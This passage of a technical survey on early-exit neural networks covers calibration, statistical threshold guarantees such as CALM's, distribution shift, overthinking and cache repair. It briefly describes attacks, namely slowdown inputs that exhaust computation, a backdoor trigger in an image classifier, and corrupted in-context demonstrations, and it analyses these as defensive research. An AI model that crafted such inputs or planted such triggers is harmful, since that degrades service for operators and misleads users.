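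$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_m(x)-\Delta_e(x)\,\big|\,\Phi_m(x)\big] = I\big(y;\,\Phi_e(x)\,\big|\,\Phi_m(x)\big) \ge 0.$$

The term on the right is a conditional mutual information, so it cannot be negative. It measures how much the finer grouping reduces uncertainty about the label $y$ when the coarser grouping is already known. In the example, the second exit could have split the 90 percent group into 25 inputs that are certain to be "yes" and 25 with an 80 percent chance of "yes". The average uncertainty in that group would then have fallen from 0.47 to 0.36 bits.

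This result covers the average within each group, so a single input can still get a worse prediction at the later exit. The theorem explains what calibration lacks, but the paper gives no method for training a network to refine its groupings and concedes that measuring them would be nearly impossible in high-dimensional problems.

Calibrating only the top probability also leaves the log loss unbounded. Suppose the true probabilities of three classes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an exit assigns them 0.7, 0.001 and 0.299. Its confidence is exactly right, but its log loss is 6.9 whenever the second class is correct, and this loss grows without limit as the 0.001 shrinks. The error rate is unaffected, because 30 percent of predictions with a calibrated confidence of 0.7 are wrong however the remaining probability is divided.

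### Predicting whether to stop

As an alternative, Kubaty and colleagues propose early-exit failure prediction. They label an input "stop" at exit $m$ if that exit is right or if no later exit is right, and "continue" otherwise. They then use AUROC to score how well the exit's confidence separates "stop" from "continue" inputs, instead of right from wrong predictions.

In the two-exit example, suppose the first exit gives confidence 1 to the 60 inputs it gets right and 0 to the other 40. Its confidence is then perfectly calibrated and separates right from wrong perfectly, but its stopping score is only 0.875, because the 20 inputs that neither exit gets right receive the same confidence as the 20 that only the second exit gets right. A confidence of 1 on all 80 "stop" inputs and 0 on the other 20 would raise the stopping score to 1.0 and reduce compute from 140 units to 120, but as a forecast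 of correctness it would have an ECE of 0.20.

To approximate such a score, they freeze the trained classifier and add a small neural network at each exit. Each network takes the five highest class probabilities at its exit and the probabilities that earlier exits gave to the same classes, and is trained on held-out examples to predict the "stop" label. The networks increase computation by about 0.001 percent.

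The table shows results for ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes. The first three numeric columns give accuracy at three computation budgets. Temperature scaling, the usual correction for miscalibration, divides all of an exit's scores by one fitted number before the softmax.

| Source of the exit score | 25% budget | 50% budget | 75% budget | ECE | Stopping score |
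|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified confidence | 48.2% | 62.4% | 65.7% | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 48.9% | 63.0% | 65.7% | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Small network trained to predict correctness | 49.1% | 63.5% | 66.6% | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| Small network trained to predict "stop" | 50.7% | 64.1% | 67.0% | 0.26 | 0.78 |

The third row is the control. The last two rows use the same kind of small network, so the difference between them comes from the training target. The new target accounts for most of the gain over temperature scaling at the lowest budget, while the small network accounts for most of it at the highest.

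On three other networks, the gain over temperature scaling ranged from 0.07 to 1.35 percentage points and was always largest at the smallest budget. These gains were modest, but they came despite much worse calibration, which supports the claim that low ECE is the wrong target for an exit rule.

Kubaty and colleagues also deliberately made a calibrated network overconfident by multiplying its temperatures by 0.3, and it then achieved better accuracy for the same computation. This is possible because, with more than two classes, changing the temperature can change which predictions have the highest confidence. In one of the paper's examples, one image has class probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, and another has 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. The first has the higher confidence. At a temperature of 0.3, its confidence rises to 0.59 and that of the second to 0.77, because a low temperature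 raises confidence more when the top class has a clear lead over the runner-up.

The experiments' method of setting thresholds also limits what we can learn from them about calibration. Each exit had its own threshold, chosen on validation data so that a fixed share of inputs would stop there. If the most confident 30 percent stop at an exit, only the order of inputs by confidence matters, not whether their confidence is near 0.9 or 0.6, so ECE was unlikely to predict performance. Calibration matters more to an operator who applies one threshold to every exit, or who wants a threshold of 0.9 to mean that at least 90 percent of the accepted answers are right.

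The paper did not test this method on language models. If the standard there is agreement with the full model, the last layer is right by definition, so there are no inputs that the network will never get right, and the "stop" label reduces to ordinary agreement. The method therefore provides its extra saving only when correctness is judged by an outside standard. A high stopping score can mean either that the answer is probably right or that the network will never get it right, so a system should not show this score to users as its confidence in the answer.

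### The case for better calibration

Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, argue that better uncertainty estimates lead to better decisions about when to exit. In MSDNet, an image classifier designed with several exits, they found that these exits often gave wrong answers with high confidence, so some inputs stopped early when they should have continued.

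Their remedy has two parts. The first is a Laplace approximation, which treats the weights of each exit's last layer as uncertain by replacing their trained values with a bell-shaped distribution around those values. It draws 50 sets of class scores from that distribution and averages the resulting probabilities. If the draws disagree about an input, the average is less confident. They also fit a temperature for each exit. The second part averages the predictions of all exits reached so far, with more weight on the deeper ones. This takes almost no extra computation because the network has already computed those predictions.

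The next table gives their results for the smallest of three network sizes, averaged over a range of budgets. CIFAR-100 has small images in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000.

| Version | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified MSDNet | 69.25% | 0.182 | 68.15% | 0.019 |
| Laplace approximation | 69.06% | 0.073 | 68.10% | 0.015 |
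| Averaging over exits | 69.97% | 0.080 | 68.27% | 0.055 |
| Both | 69.84% | 0.017 | 68.31% | 0.052 |

Combining the Laplace approximation with averaging improves accuracy on both datasets and cuts the ECE on CIFAR-100 to a tenth. The gain in accuracy is hard to credit to calibration, though, given how each method performed alone across three datasets and three network sizes. The Laplace approximation lowered the ECE in all nine cases but also slightly lowered accuracy each time. Averaging raised accuracy in all nine, including for two ImageNet networks whose ECE it made worse.

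Another experiment by Meronen and colleagues further supports the argument. On CIFAR-100, they used the improved model to decide when to stop but scored the unmodified model's answers. Accuracy still rose, so part of the benefit came from better decisions about when to stop. However, the improved model included the averaging, so this experiment does not isolate calibration either. Averaging brings evidence from earlier exits into the decision. Kubaty and colleagues also found this evidence useful, as their small network did better at the middle and high budgets when it was given earlier exits' predictions.

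The findings of the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Both papers show that a richer exit score helps, and both set their thresholds with the same published procedure, so the order in which the score ranks the inputs is decisive. Meronen and colleagues improved both this order and calibration, while Kubaty and colleagues improved the order further but made calibration worse.

### Choosing a threshold from a sample

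Even a poorly calibrated score can support a sound exit rule if the operator tests each threshold on examples. The simplest method is to try many thresholds and keep the lowest one that performs well enough. Valade (2024), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Dynamic Self-Speculative Decoding*, does this for four output heads attached to Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each head, Valade finds the lowest threshold at which the head's prediction matches the full model's top token on the required share, say 90 percent, of calibration tokens scoring above that threshold.

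Valade claims that accepted predictions will then match the full model's with at least that probability. But the match rate in a sample can be higher than the true rate. If the true rate were 80 percent, a sample of 20 accepted tokens would still contain 19 or more matches about 7 percent of the time, and trying many thresholds makes such a lucky result more likely. A large sample reduces the problem, but tokens from the same document resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tokens would.

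In the same experiments, the entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out it is, was a better score than the top probability for separating matches from mismatches in all six model sizes. Heads that started as copies of the model's final output head tended to be overconfident even when wrong, while heads that started from random weights learned to produce more useful uncertainty estimates. Salfati's heads on Mistral 7B also started as copies, which may be one reason they were so often confident and wrong.

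### CALM's test for an acceptable threshold

CALM, the system that Schuster and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a statistical test to the choice of threshold. The operator picks a measure of dissimilarity $D$ between two texts, scaled from 0 to 1, a tolerance $\delta$, and a failure probability $\epsilon$. For textual consistency, the aim is

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[D(Y_{\text{early}}, Y_{\text{full}})\big] \le \delta\Big) \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

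The expectation is an average over new prompts, and the probability is over the random choice of calibration prompts. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, at least 95 percent of possible calibration samples give a threshold that keeps the average dissimilarity at or below 0.1. Risk consistency replaces $D$ with the loss of quality relative to the full model, measured against reference answers.

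The procedure starts with a list of thresholds from strict to lenient, such as 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. For the strictest one, the model generates an early-exit output for each of $n$ calibration prompts, and the operator computes the average dissimilarity $\hat{E}$ from the full model's outputs. The next step is a p-value, an upper limit on the chance of seeing an average this low if the true average were above the tolerance. In its simplest form, it is

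$$p = e^{-2n\,\max(0,\;\delta-\hat{E})^2}.$$

If $p \le \epsilon$, the threshold passes and the operator tests the next one. Testing stops at the first failure, and the last threshold to pass becomes the exit threshold. If the strictest threshold fails, the system always runs the full model.

For example, suppose an operator tests 1,000 prompts with a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, and the thresholds 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 give average dissimilarities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.07. The p-values are about 0.000003, 0.007 and 0.17, so the operator uses 0.90, the lowest threshold with a p-value below 0.05. The plainer method would have chosen 0.85, which stayed within the tolerance on the sample, but its margin was too small to rule out chance.

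The fixed order makes it safe to test many thresholds. The operator can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\epsilon$. If the operator instead tested every threshold and kept the best, each bad one would have its own chance to pass. Schuster and colleagues use a tighter formula than the one above, so more thresholds pass with the same guarantee.

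The researchers tested CALM on a version of T5, Google's text-generation model, that had eight decoder layers and had been trained to make predictions after each one. The exit score was the gap between the two highest probabilities. The table shows the average number of decoder layers used per token and the estimated speed-up of the whole model.

| Requirement | News summaries | English–French translation | Question answering |
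|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilarity at most 0.1 | 5.73 layers, 1.4× | 3.35 layers, 2.0× | 1.65 layers, 1.6× |
| Dissimilarity at most 0.25 | 2.62 layers, 2.6× | 1.76 layers, 2.8× | 1.03 layers, 1.9× |
| Quality loss at most 0.02 | 3.75 layers, 2.0× | 3.19 layers, 2.1× | 1.65 layers, 1.6× |
| Quality loss at most 0.05 | 1.73 layers, 3.5× | 1.96 layers, 2.7× | 1.65 layers, 1.6× |

The savings are large, and a perfect exit rule would have needed only 1.2 to 1.5 layers on average. But they come from a small model trained to exit early, so they are weak evidence about early exit in an ordinary chat model. On summaries, the exit checks at least doubled the arithmetic per token, and the model ran faster only because the next layer could start before the check had finished. A score that takes less computation, the similarity between the states of neighbouring layers, allowed almost no exits on summaries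 except at the setting that tolerated the most quality loss. That fits Kaplan's finding that changes in the state are a poor guide to whether the prediction has settled.

The tolerances also need to be chosen carefully. An average dissimilarity of 0.1 allows one output in ten to share nothing with the full model's output if the other nine are identical to it. On summaries, the full model scored about 38 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference, so a permitted loss of 0.05, or 5 points, is 13 percent of its score. A wrong digit could be the most serious error in a summary, yet it barely changes scores of this kind.

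Schuster and colleagues also found that errors near the start of an output do more damage, because later tokens build on them. They therefore lower the threshold as the text gets longer, and calibrate the whole schedule through a single number. The test compares finished outputs, so its guarantee accounts for any harm an early error does to the rest of the text.

### Guarantees from a hundred examples

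CALM's calibration sets held about 8,000 prompts, according to Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, who wanted methods that work with 100. They offer two, of different strength. (Their paper swaps the symbols, with $\epsilon$ for the tolerance and $\delta$ for the failure probability. The formula below keeps CALM's notation.)

Their weaker guarantee, called risk control in expectation, chooses the lowest threshold $\lambda$ for which

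$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \delta,$$

where $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the $n$ calibration examples and $B$ is the largest possible loss. This amounts to adding one imaginary example with the worst possible result. With 100 examples, a tolerance of 0.05 and $B = 1$, the average loss in the sample must be at most 0.0405. The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration samples that the operator might have drawn, so a particular unlucky sample can lead to a threshold that breaks the limit.

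The stronger guarantee holds with a chosen probability, as CALM's does. For each threshold, the method computes an upper bound on the true average loss that holds with, for example, 90 percent probability. It then moves from strict thresholds to lenient ones and chooses the last one before the bound exceeds the tolerance.

On ImageNet, Jazbec and colleagues allowed each of four image classifiers to make at most five more errors per hundred images when stopping early than when running in full. With 100 calibration images, the weaker guarantee reduced the number of layers used by about 61 percent on average, and the stronger one by about 46 percent. The average loss on test images stayed within the limit for every network. With 1,000 calibration images, the difference between the two methods shrank.

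They also repeated CALM's summarisation and question-answering experiments with 100 and 1,000 calibration examples. Their high-probability method saved more layers than CALM's test under the same guarantee, especially with 100 examples. One reason is that CALM counts only losses in quality. If early exit makes ten outputs in a hundred worse by 0.5 and ten others better by 0.5, average quality stays the same, but CALM records an average loss of 0.05. The newer method lets the gains offset the losses.

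A rule that stops early saves fewer layers when it must guarantee good probabilities than when it must guarantee good answers. In a task that labels every pixel of a street scene, Jazbec and colleagues limited either the loss of labelling accuracy or the increase in the Brier score, which penalises bad probabilities. With a tolerance of 0.05 and the simplest confidence measure, the accuracy limit saved 34 percent of the layers and the Brier limit saved only 14 percent. With a tolerance of 0.01, the Brier limit allowed no early exits. An operator who shows users the confidence from an early exit therefore needs a separate guarantee for it.

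Both of these methods assume that results improve with depth on average, but not the much stronger property that each input's prediction improves at every exit. With that property, a system could stop whenever it ran out of time and never be worse off for having continued. Kubaty and colleagues say that most early-exit networks lack it, and cite a 2023 paper by Jazbec and co-authors that adjusts a trained network's outputs to bring it closer to this ideal.

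The weaker assumption held for the accuracy and Brier score of the four ImageNet networks. It is less safe for language models without early-exit training. Joshi and colleagues found that confidence on MMLU got worse for several layers after accuracy had settled, so the Brier score probably rose over those layers. CALM's test does not need the assumption, so it remains valid in such cases, but it may choose a stricter threshold than necessary.

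### Inputs unlike the calibration set

All these guarantees keep the average loss relative to the full model within a chosen tolerance, for inputs drawn at random from the same source as the calibration examples. They do not limit how often the full model is wrong or apply to any particular input or type of input.

Suppose that 90 of 100 calibration prompts are easy, with an average loss of 0.02, and 10 are hard, with an average loss of 0.30. The overall average is 0.048, so the threshold meets a tolerance of 0.05, ignoring the margin for sampling error. Users with hard prompts already get six times the loss that the tolerance seems to allow. If half of next month's prompts are hard, the average rises to 0.16, even though neither the model nor the threshold has changed. Kaplan's results show that the threshold a text needs can vary widely with its type, so a change in what users ask for could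 realistically break the guarantee. Jazbec and colleagues leave the problem of changing inputs to future work. To detect a rise in loss, an operator would have to keep running the full model on some live inputs and comparing its outputs with the early ones.

Calibration is just as sensitive to such changes. Kubaty and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs and tested it on other kinds of pictures with the same classes. Temperature scaling cut the ECE on photographs from 0.21 to 0.02, but raised it on clip art from 0.04 to 0.18. The ECE also rose on paintings, sketches, infographics and quick drawings. (The paper's text states that scaling reduced the error on these pictures, but its figures show a clear increase.) The network was probably underconfident on photographs, so the correction raised its confidence on everything, including pictures that it mostly got wrong. The exit score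 that Kubaty and colleagues proposed beat temperature scaling in 10 of the 15 comparisons on unfamiliar pictures, a weaker record than on familiar ones.

An attacker can do more harm than an accidental change in the inputs, because the attacker chooses inputs for their effect on the exit rule. Inputs that make an early layer confidently wrong would raise the average loss above the tolerance. The theorems do not cover such inputs, because they are not random draws from the calibration source.

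Meronen and colleagues mention that poor uncertainty estimates leave early-exit networks vulnerable to slowdown attacks, in which someone crafts inputs that keep every early confidence below the threshold, so that every token runs through all the layers. The output is then the same as the full model's, so the quality guarantee still holds, but the attack removes the saving in computation, which none of these methods guarantees. In the two-exit example, computation would rise from 140 units back to 200.

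A language model could use more computation on a token with early exit than without it. In Kaplan's 28-layer model, four failed checks would add the equivalent of about 20 layers of computation to every token. A service that had bought hardware for the average amount of computation could run short of capacity.

Better calibration would not necessarily prevent this. An accurate exit should report low confidence on a truly ambiguous input, and a confidence threshold then sends that input to later layers. A rule that also stops on inputs that later layers would get wrong might limit the damage, but Kubaty and colleagues did not test theirs against attackers, who could instead craft inputs that lower the stopping score.

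## When an earlier layer is right and the last layer is wrong

Most tests of early exit count any departure from the full model's output as a loss, but sometimes an earlier layer has the right answer and the last layer does not. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, introduced the term overthinking for inputs on which some layer before the last already gives the correct prediction. Overthinking wastes computation if the last layer is also right, and it is destructive if the last layer is wrong. (Work on reasoning models, such as *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025), uses the same word for chains of thought that run too long, which is a separate problem.)

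### Image classifiers

Kaya and colleagues attached six small classifiers to each of four image networks, at depths between 15 and 90 percent of the total computation. In one version they trained only these classifiers, so the network's final predictions stayed the same.

The main example is VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet. The last layer classified 59 percent of the images correctly. For another 16 percent, the last layer was wrong but at least one earlier classifier was right. Choosing the best exit for each image would therefore give 75 percent accuracy. The gap between ideal and actual accuracy was 14 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet as a whole, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 4 on CIFAR-10. Up to half of a network's errors were of this destructive kind.

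The wasteful kind was far more common. Between 69 percent of inputs (Tiny ImageNet) and 95 percent (CIFAR-10) did not need the full depth.

Kaya and colleagues suggest that later layers sometimes pick up fine details that lead to wrong predictions. In one image, the first classifier correctly identified a banana, apparently from its overall shape, while the full network predicted "ice cream", apparently because of the banana's exposed tip.

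A confidence threshold recovered little of the lost accuracy. The best threshold raised VGG-16's accuracy from 58.6 to 60.4 percent, a gain of less than 2 of the 16 available points. The correct predictions that later layers overturned had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions, so a rule that stops at high confidence tends to miss them.

The threshold worked much better against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network. Kaya and colleagues used a network that answered "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of an image. On these images, the fourth internal classifier was right 87 percent of the time and the last layer only 12 percent. Stopping once confidence reached 0.8 restored accuracy to 84 percent, because the early predictions were both correct and confident and the last few layers caused the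 errors.

### False demonstrations in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for destructive overthinking in 11 language models on 14 text classification datasets, using the logit lens to read predictions from each layer. They gave each model up to 40 demonstrations, which are solved examples placed in the prompt before the item to classify. In one condition all the labels were correct, and in the other they changed every label by a fixed rule, so that positive film reviews carried the label "negative" and negative ones "positive".

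The accuracy measure corrects for a model's general preference for one label. With two classes, a prediction counts as correct if the right label's probability is above its median over the dataset. Halawi and colleagues call this "calibrated" accuracy, but it does not measure whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

At early layers, correct and false demonstrations led to similar accuracy. The accuracies then diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call critical layers, which were nearly the same for every dataset within a model. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, they diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy rose with correct demonstrations and fell with false ones.

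To find the cause, they set the outputs of the later layers to zero, then zeroed only the attention heads or only the feed-forward blocks in those layers. The table gives average accuracy over the 14 datasets.

| Part removed from the later layers | GPT-J, false labels | GPT-J, correct labels | GPT2-XL, false labels | GPT-NeoX-20B, false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% | 42.0% | 45.2% |
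| Everything | 47.7% | 64.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| Attention only | 47.6% | 64.5% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Feed-forward only | 38.0% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, late attention accounts for almost the whole effect. The evidence is weaker in other models. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the gain is smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points, and removing late attention did not help.

The responsible heads seem to copy labels from similar examples. Suppose the prompt labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport", and the new item is "beet". Such a head attends to the "sport" labels after the other vegetables and raises the probability of "sport" as the answer. Halawi and colleagues used only a toy dataset to score every head in GPT-J by how much more it attended to labels of same-class examples than to other labels. Removing the top five heads, about 1 percent of the total, narrowed the accuracy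 gap between correct and false demonstrations by an average of 39 percent on the 14 real datasets. Removing five random heads had little effect. When the demonstrations were correct, removing the top five heads lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on average, though by 6 points on Ethos, a hate-speech dataset.

Whether the last layer is "wrong" depends on what the user wants. Someone who gives 40 reviews the opposite of their usual labels may have made a systematic mistake, or may want the labels reversed. If they want the reversal, the last layer's labels are correct and the middle layer's are not. One result suggests that the middle layers rely on the ordinary meaning of the labels. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" and kept the demonstrations false, early exit no longer beat chance on the film reviews.

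### Protection against corrupted contexts

A fixed cut at the critical layer applies to good prompts as well as bad ones. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, choose the exit separately for each prompt and limit the average harm that a context can do. They define harm relative to the zero-shot answer, which is what the full model gives without any context:

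$$\ell_c = \ell\big(\bar{y}_\lambda(x,c),\,y\big) - \ell\big(\hat{y}(x),\,y\big).$$

Here $\bar{y}_\lambda(x,c)$ is the system's answer to question $x$ with context $c$, $\hat{y}(x)$ is the zero-shot answer, $y$ is the correct answer, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The result is 1 if the context turned a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

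The system uses an ordinary exit threshold $\lambda$, but if no layer reaches it, the system discards the context and returns the zero-shot answer. Wynn and colleagues allow exits only in the upper half of the network because the lower layers often gave wrong answers with high confidence. They choose $\lambda$ with a test like CALM's to keep average harm within the tolerance.

Tests of the method covered eight classification tasks with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and a version of each trained for early exit, and reading-comprehension questions with T5-Large. In the main tests, half the contexts were helpful and half harmful. Average harm stayed within the tolerance for every model and task.

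That result alone is weak evidence, because a threshold that no layer can reach makes the system ignore every context, which reduces the harm to zero. The system should also be judged by how much of the benefit from good contexts it keeps. On some datasets, a range of thresholds kept at least 95 percent of the accuracy gained from correct demonstrations and was still more accurate than the full model when demonstrations were false. On others, more protection against false demonstrations meant less benefit from correct ones.

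In Wynn and colleagues' method, as in Jazbec and colleagues', benefits can cancel harm. Suppose 50 prompts have bad contexts, which spoil 15 answers, and 50 have good contexts, which fix 12. The average harm is 0.03, within a tolerance of 0.05, although 30 percent of the people with bad contexts got a worse answer than they would have had without any context. Counting only losses, as CALM does, is stricter, but Wynn and colleagues' method ran 53 percent fewer layers on the classification tasks at a tolerance of 0.05. Wynn and colleagues found that even the stricter version could exceed the tolerance among only the prompts with false demonstrations.

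The zero-shot baseline suits tasks that a model can do without help, but it is of little use when the necessary facts appear only in the context, as when a doctor asks about a patient's notes. Wynn and colleagues also do not resolve the case of a prompt that mixes helpful and harmful material.

### What hindsight can show

Kaya and colleagues' figure of 75 percent counts an image as solved if any of seven predictions matches the correct answer. Varied predictions can therefore raise the score even when they are guesses. In a task with two classes, six random guesses would include the right answer 98 percent of the time. With Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes, random guessing at the six early exits would account for only about 1 of the 16 percentage points they add for VGG-16. But a network whose predictions switch between two similar dog breeds is close to the two-class case, so some of the remaining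 points are probably luck too.

Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, provide a more extreme example. For each question, they searched for a sequence of layers, with some skipped or repeated, that made a frozen model give the correct answer. On ARC-Easy, which has multiple-choice science questions, the search raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model from 76.0 to 95.8 percent, and a much weaker model, OLMoE, from 24.8 percent, about the level of guessing, to the same 95.8 percent. Ten independent guesses among four options would include the right one 94 percent of the time, so such scores are weak evidence of what a model can do. Guessing explains less of the gain on free-answer mathematics, where the search raised the Llama model from 10.0 to 84.2 percent on the easiest problems.

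In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) call this kind of hindsight a "multiple-comparisons trap". When they reordered the answer options in ARC-AGI puzzles, two thirds of the layer sequences that a search had accepted no longer worked.

They also tested how well a practical rule could choose among only three candidate answers per MMLU question. One came from the ordinary full pass, one from a layer sequence fitted to ten solved examples per subject, and one from chain-of-thought reasoning. Averaged over seven models, the full pass scored 66.0 percent and chain of thought scored 69.2. Choosing the correct answer whenever it was among the three would have scored 81.6. Their best rule, which compared the model's confidence in the candidates, scored 71.2, gaining 2.0 of the 12.4 points available above chain of thought.

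Training a network to select layers has not solved the problem. *Dr.LLM* (Heakl, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) used searches with known answers to train small networks that decide which layers to skip or repeat. The networks raised accuracy by an average of 2.25 points on the kinds of task used in training, but lowered it by 0.85 points on other tasks.

### What a system would have to observe

To improve on the last layer, a system needs a signal, available without the correct answer, that marks the inputs on which an earlier layer is more likely to be right. With $s$ for the signal, it should prefer the early answer only if

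$$\mathbb{P}(\text{early answer right} \mid s) > \mathbb{P}(\text{last answer right} \mid s).$$

A signal can carry information about which layer is right and still lower accuracy when used to choose between them. Suppose that on 100 inputs both layers are right 50 times, only the early layer 10 times, only the last layer 25 times, and neither 15 times. The last layer alone scores 75, and choosing the right layer whenever there is one would score 85. Now suppose a signal flags 6 of the 10 inputs where only the early layer is right and 10 of the 25 where only the last layer is. It flags the first group at a higher rate (60 percent against 40), but switching to the early layer's answer on flagged inputs gains 6 correct answers and loses 10, which lowers the score to 71.

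Disagreement between layers is one possible sign that the final prediction is wrong. Kaya and colleagues added up the distances between the final distribution and each earlier one to get a "confusion" score. In VGG-16, only 5.5 percent of wrong final predictions had less confusion than the average correct one, while 24 percent had more confidence. Confusion therefore seems useful for flagging possible errors, but it does not identify which earlier layer, if any, was right, and computing it requires running the whole network.

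Knowing where a context came from may be more useful. In Halawi and colleagues' experiment, cutting GPT-J's later layers raised accuracy by 10.3 points when the demonstrations were false and lowered it by 1.5 points when they were correct. The cut would therefore raise average accuracy if more than about 13 percent of prompts had entirely false demonstrations. An operator could estimate that share by auditing a sample of prompts, and could apply the cut only to contexts from sources that have often supplied false demonstrations. These figures come from one 2021 model and one family of tasks.

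For many errors, there is no correct early answer to recover. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examines clips that a model identified correctly from the sound but wrongly from its own written caption. In 84.9 percent of these errors, the wrong answer formed before the output layer, typically at about the depth where right answers emerge, and later layers did not revise it. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) studies four language models answering short factual questions and reports that the first half to two thirds of the layers held only a weak trace of the answer. Wrong answers then formed in the same way as right ones, so they are hard to tell apart by looking at the layers.

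### From labels to open-ended text

An early layer can look right more easily in classification than in open-ended text. The experimenter compares the probabilities of a few known labels, so the correct label only has to be slightly more probable than the others. In open-ended text, the correct token has to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, and the answer usually continues for several more tokens.

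Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on questions such as where a person was born. In a substantial share of failures, the first token of the correct answer was readable in the middle layers, but the model's final output was a different token. "Readable" means that the correct token scored higher than a set of up to eight wrong answers of the same type, so it was not necessarily the layer's top prediction, and making this comparison requires knowing the correct answer. Editing the final state to strengthen the correct first token recovered that token for most failures in most models, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

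The reading-comprehension test by Wynn and colleagues is the closest to open-ended use, though its answers are short. With misleading passages, the zero-shot answer was better than the early-exit answer on about 20 percent of questions at a threshold of 0.5. At the thresholds their method chose, the system fell back to the zero-shot answer on only 3 percent of these questions, and that answer was better 71 percent of the time. The fallback was therefore used in roughly a tenth of the cases where it could have helped. This estimate is uncertain because the dataset has no correct answers for questions with misleading passages, so they used answers generated by GPT-5 as the standard. They warn that their rule may work less well on longer outputs, where a harmful response might have high confidence on only one or two tokens.

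## What happens when generated text depends on early predictions

When a model generates text, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early exit affects later predictions as well as the current one. In a task such as classifying a review, a wrong early prediction affects only one answer.

One way an early prediction can affect later tokens is through the text itself. If an early layer completes "75 / 5 =" with "75" instead of "15", the full network could generate the next few tokens and still continue the wrong answer, because "miles per gallon" is the natural continuation. Using more layers for later tokens doesn't remove the wrong token from the text.

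The other is through the key-value cache. In each layer, attention compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from every earlier token, then uses the resulting weights to average those tokens' value vectors. Leaving out the rotation that marks a key's position, layer $\ell$ computes the key and value of token $t$ from the state that reaches it:

$$k_{\ell,t} = W^K_\ell\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1,t}), \qquad v_{\ell,t} = W^V_\ell\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1,t}).$$

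The model stores each token's keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. But a token that exits at layer 14 of 28 has no keys or values in layers 15 to 28. If the next token runs through all the layers, it can't attend to the earlier token in those layers. Shen and Zou (2026) call this the "KV Cache Absence" problem in *River-LLM*.

### Filling the gaps

The usual repair, which CALM also used, is state propagation. The system feeds the exit layer's state to every skipped layer as if the layers in between had added nothing, so for an exit at layer $e$ it computes

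$$\tilde{k}_{\ell,t} = W^K_\ell\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{e,t}), \qquad \tilde{v}_{\ell,t} = W^V_\ell\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{e,t}) \qquad \text{for } \ell > e.$$

The entries for layer $e+1$ are exact, because that layer would have received $h_e$ as its input. Entries for higher layers omit what the skipped layers would have contributed. The repair takes much less computation than running the layers. *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (2026) applies it to a robot-control model, where a skipped layer runs only its normalisation, the key and value projections, and the key rotation.

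*An Efficient Inference Framework for Early-exit Large Language Models* (Miao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that processes several texts together in a batch. The batch stops only after every text in it has met the exit condition at some layer, so one difficult token keeps the whole batch running. The system then fills the cache for all the texts.

Other systems avoid the approximation, but each method has a drawback. A system can exclude tokens from attention in the upper layers where their entries are missing, which loses information. It can save a token's exit state and run the skipped layers later, when another token needs them, but this undoes much of the reduction in computation. It can also require each token to exit at the same layer as the previous token or a lower one, so that the entries it needs are always available, but then a difficult word late in a sentence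 can't use more layers than an easy word before it.

Shen and Zou timed these options on Llama 3.2 1B at matched accuracy on GSM8K. Hiding tokens required the most layers, because the model had to exit later to make up for the lost information. Recomputing the entries used fewer layers, but the repair took a lot of time. State propagation was slower than the rule that exits can only get earlier. They estimate that the model would be 3.3 times as fast if each token exited at the first layer that matches the final prediction, and if repairing the cache and deciding when to exit took no time. They report that the actual gain with these repairs was marginal.

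*FlexEE* (Xie, Li and Kang, 2026) postpones the repair because it targets machines that keep some layers in slow memory, where loading a layer's weights takes longer than using them. State propagation still needs the weights of every skipped layer. FlexEE instead keeps the exit state until the next token reaches the first skipped layer, then processes the two together, so it loads each layer's weights once for both.

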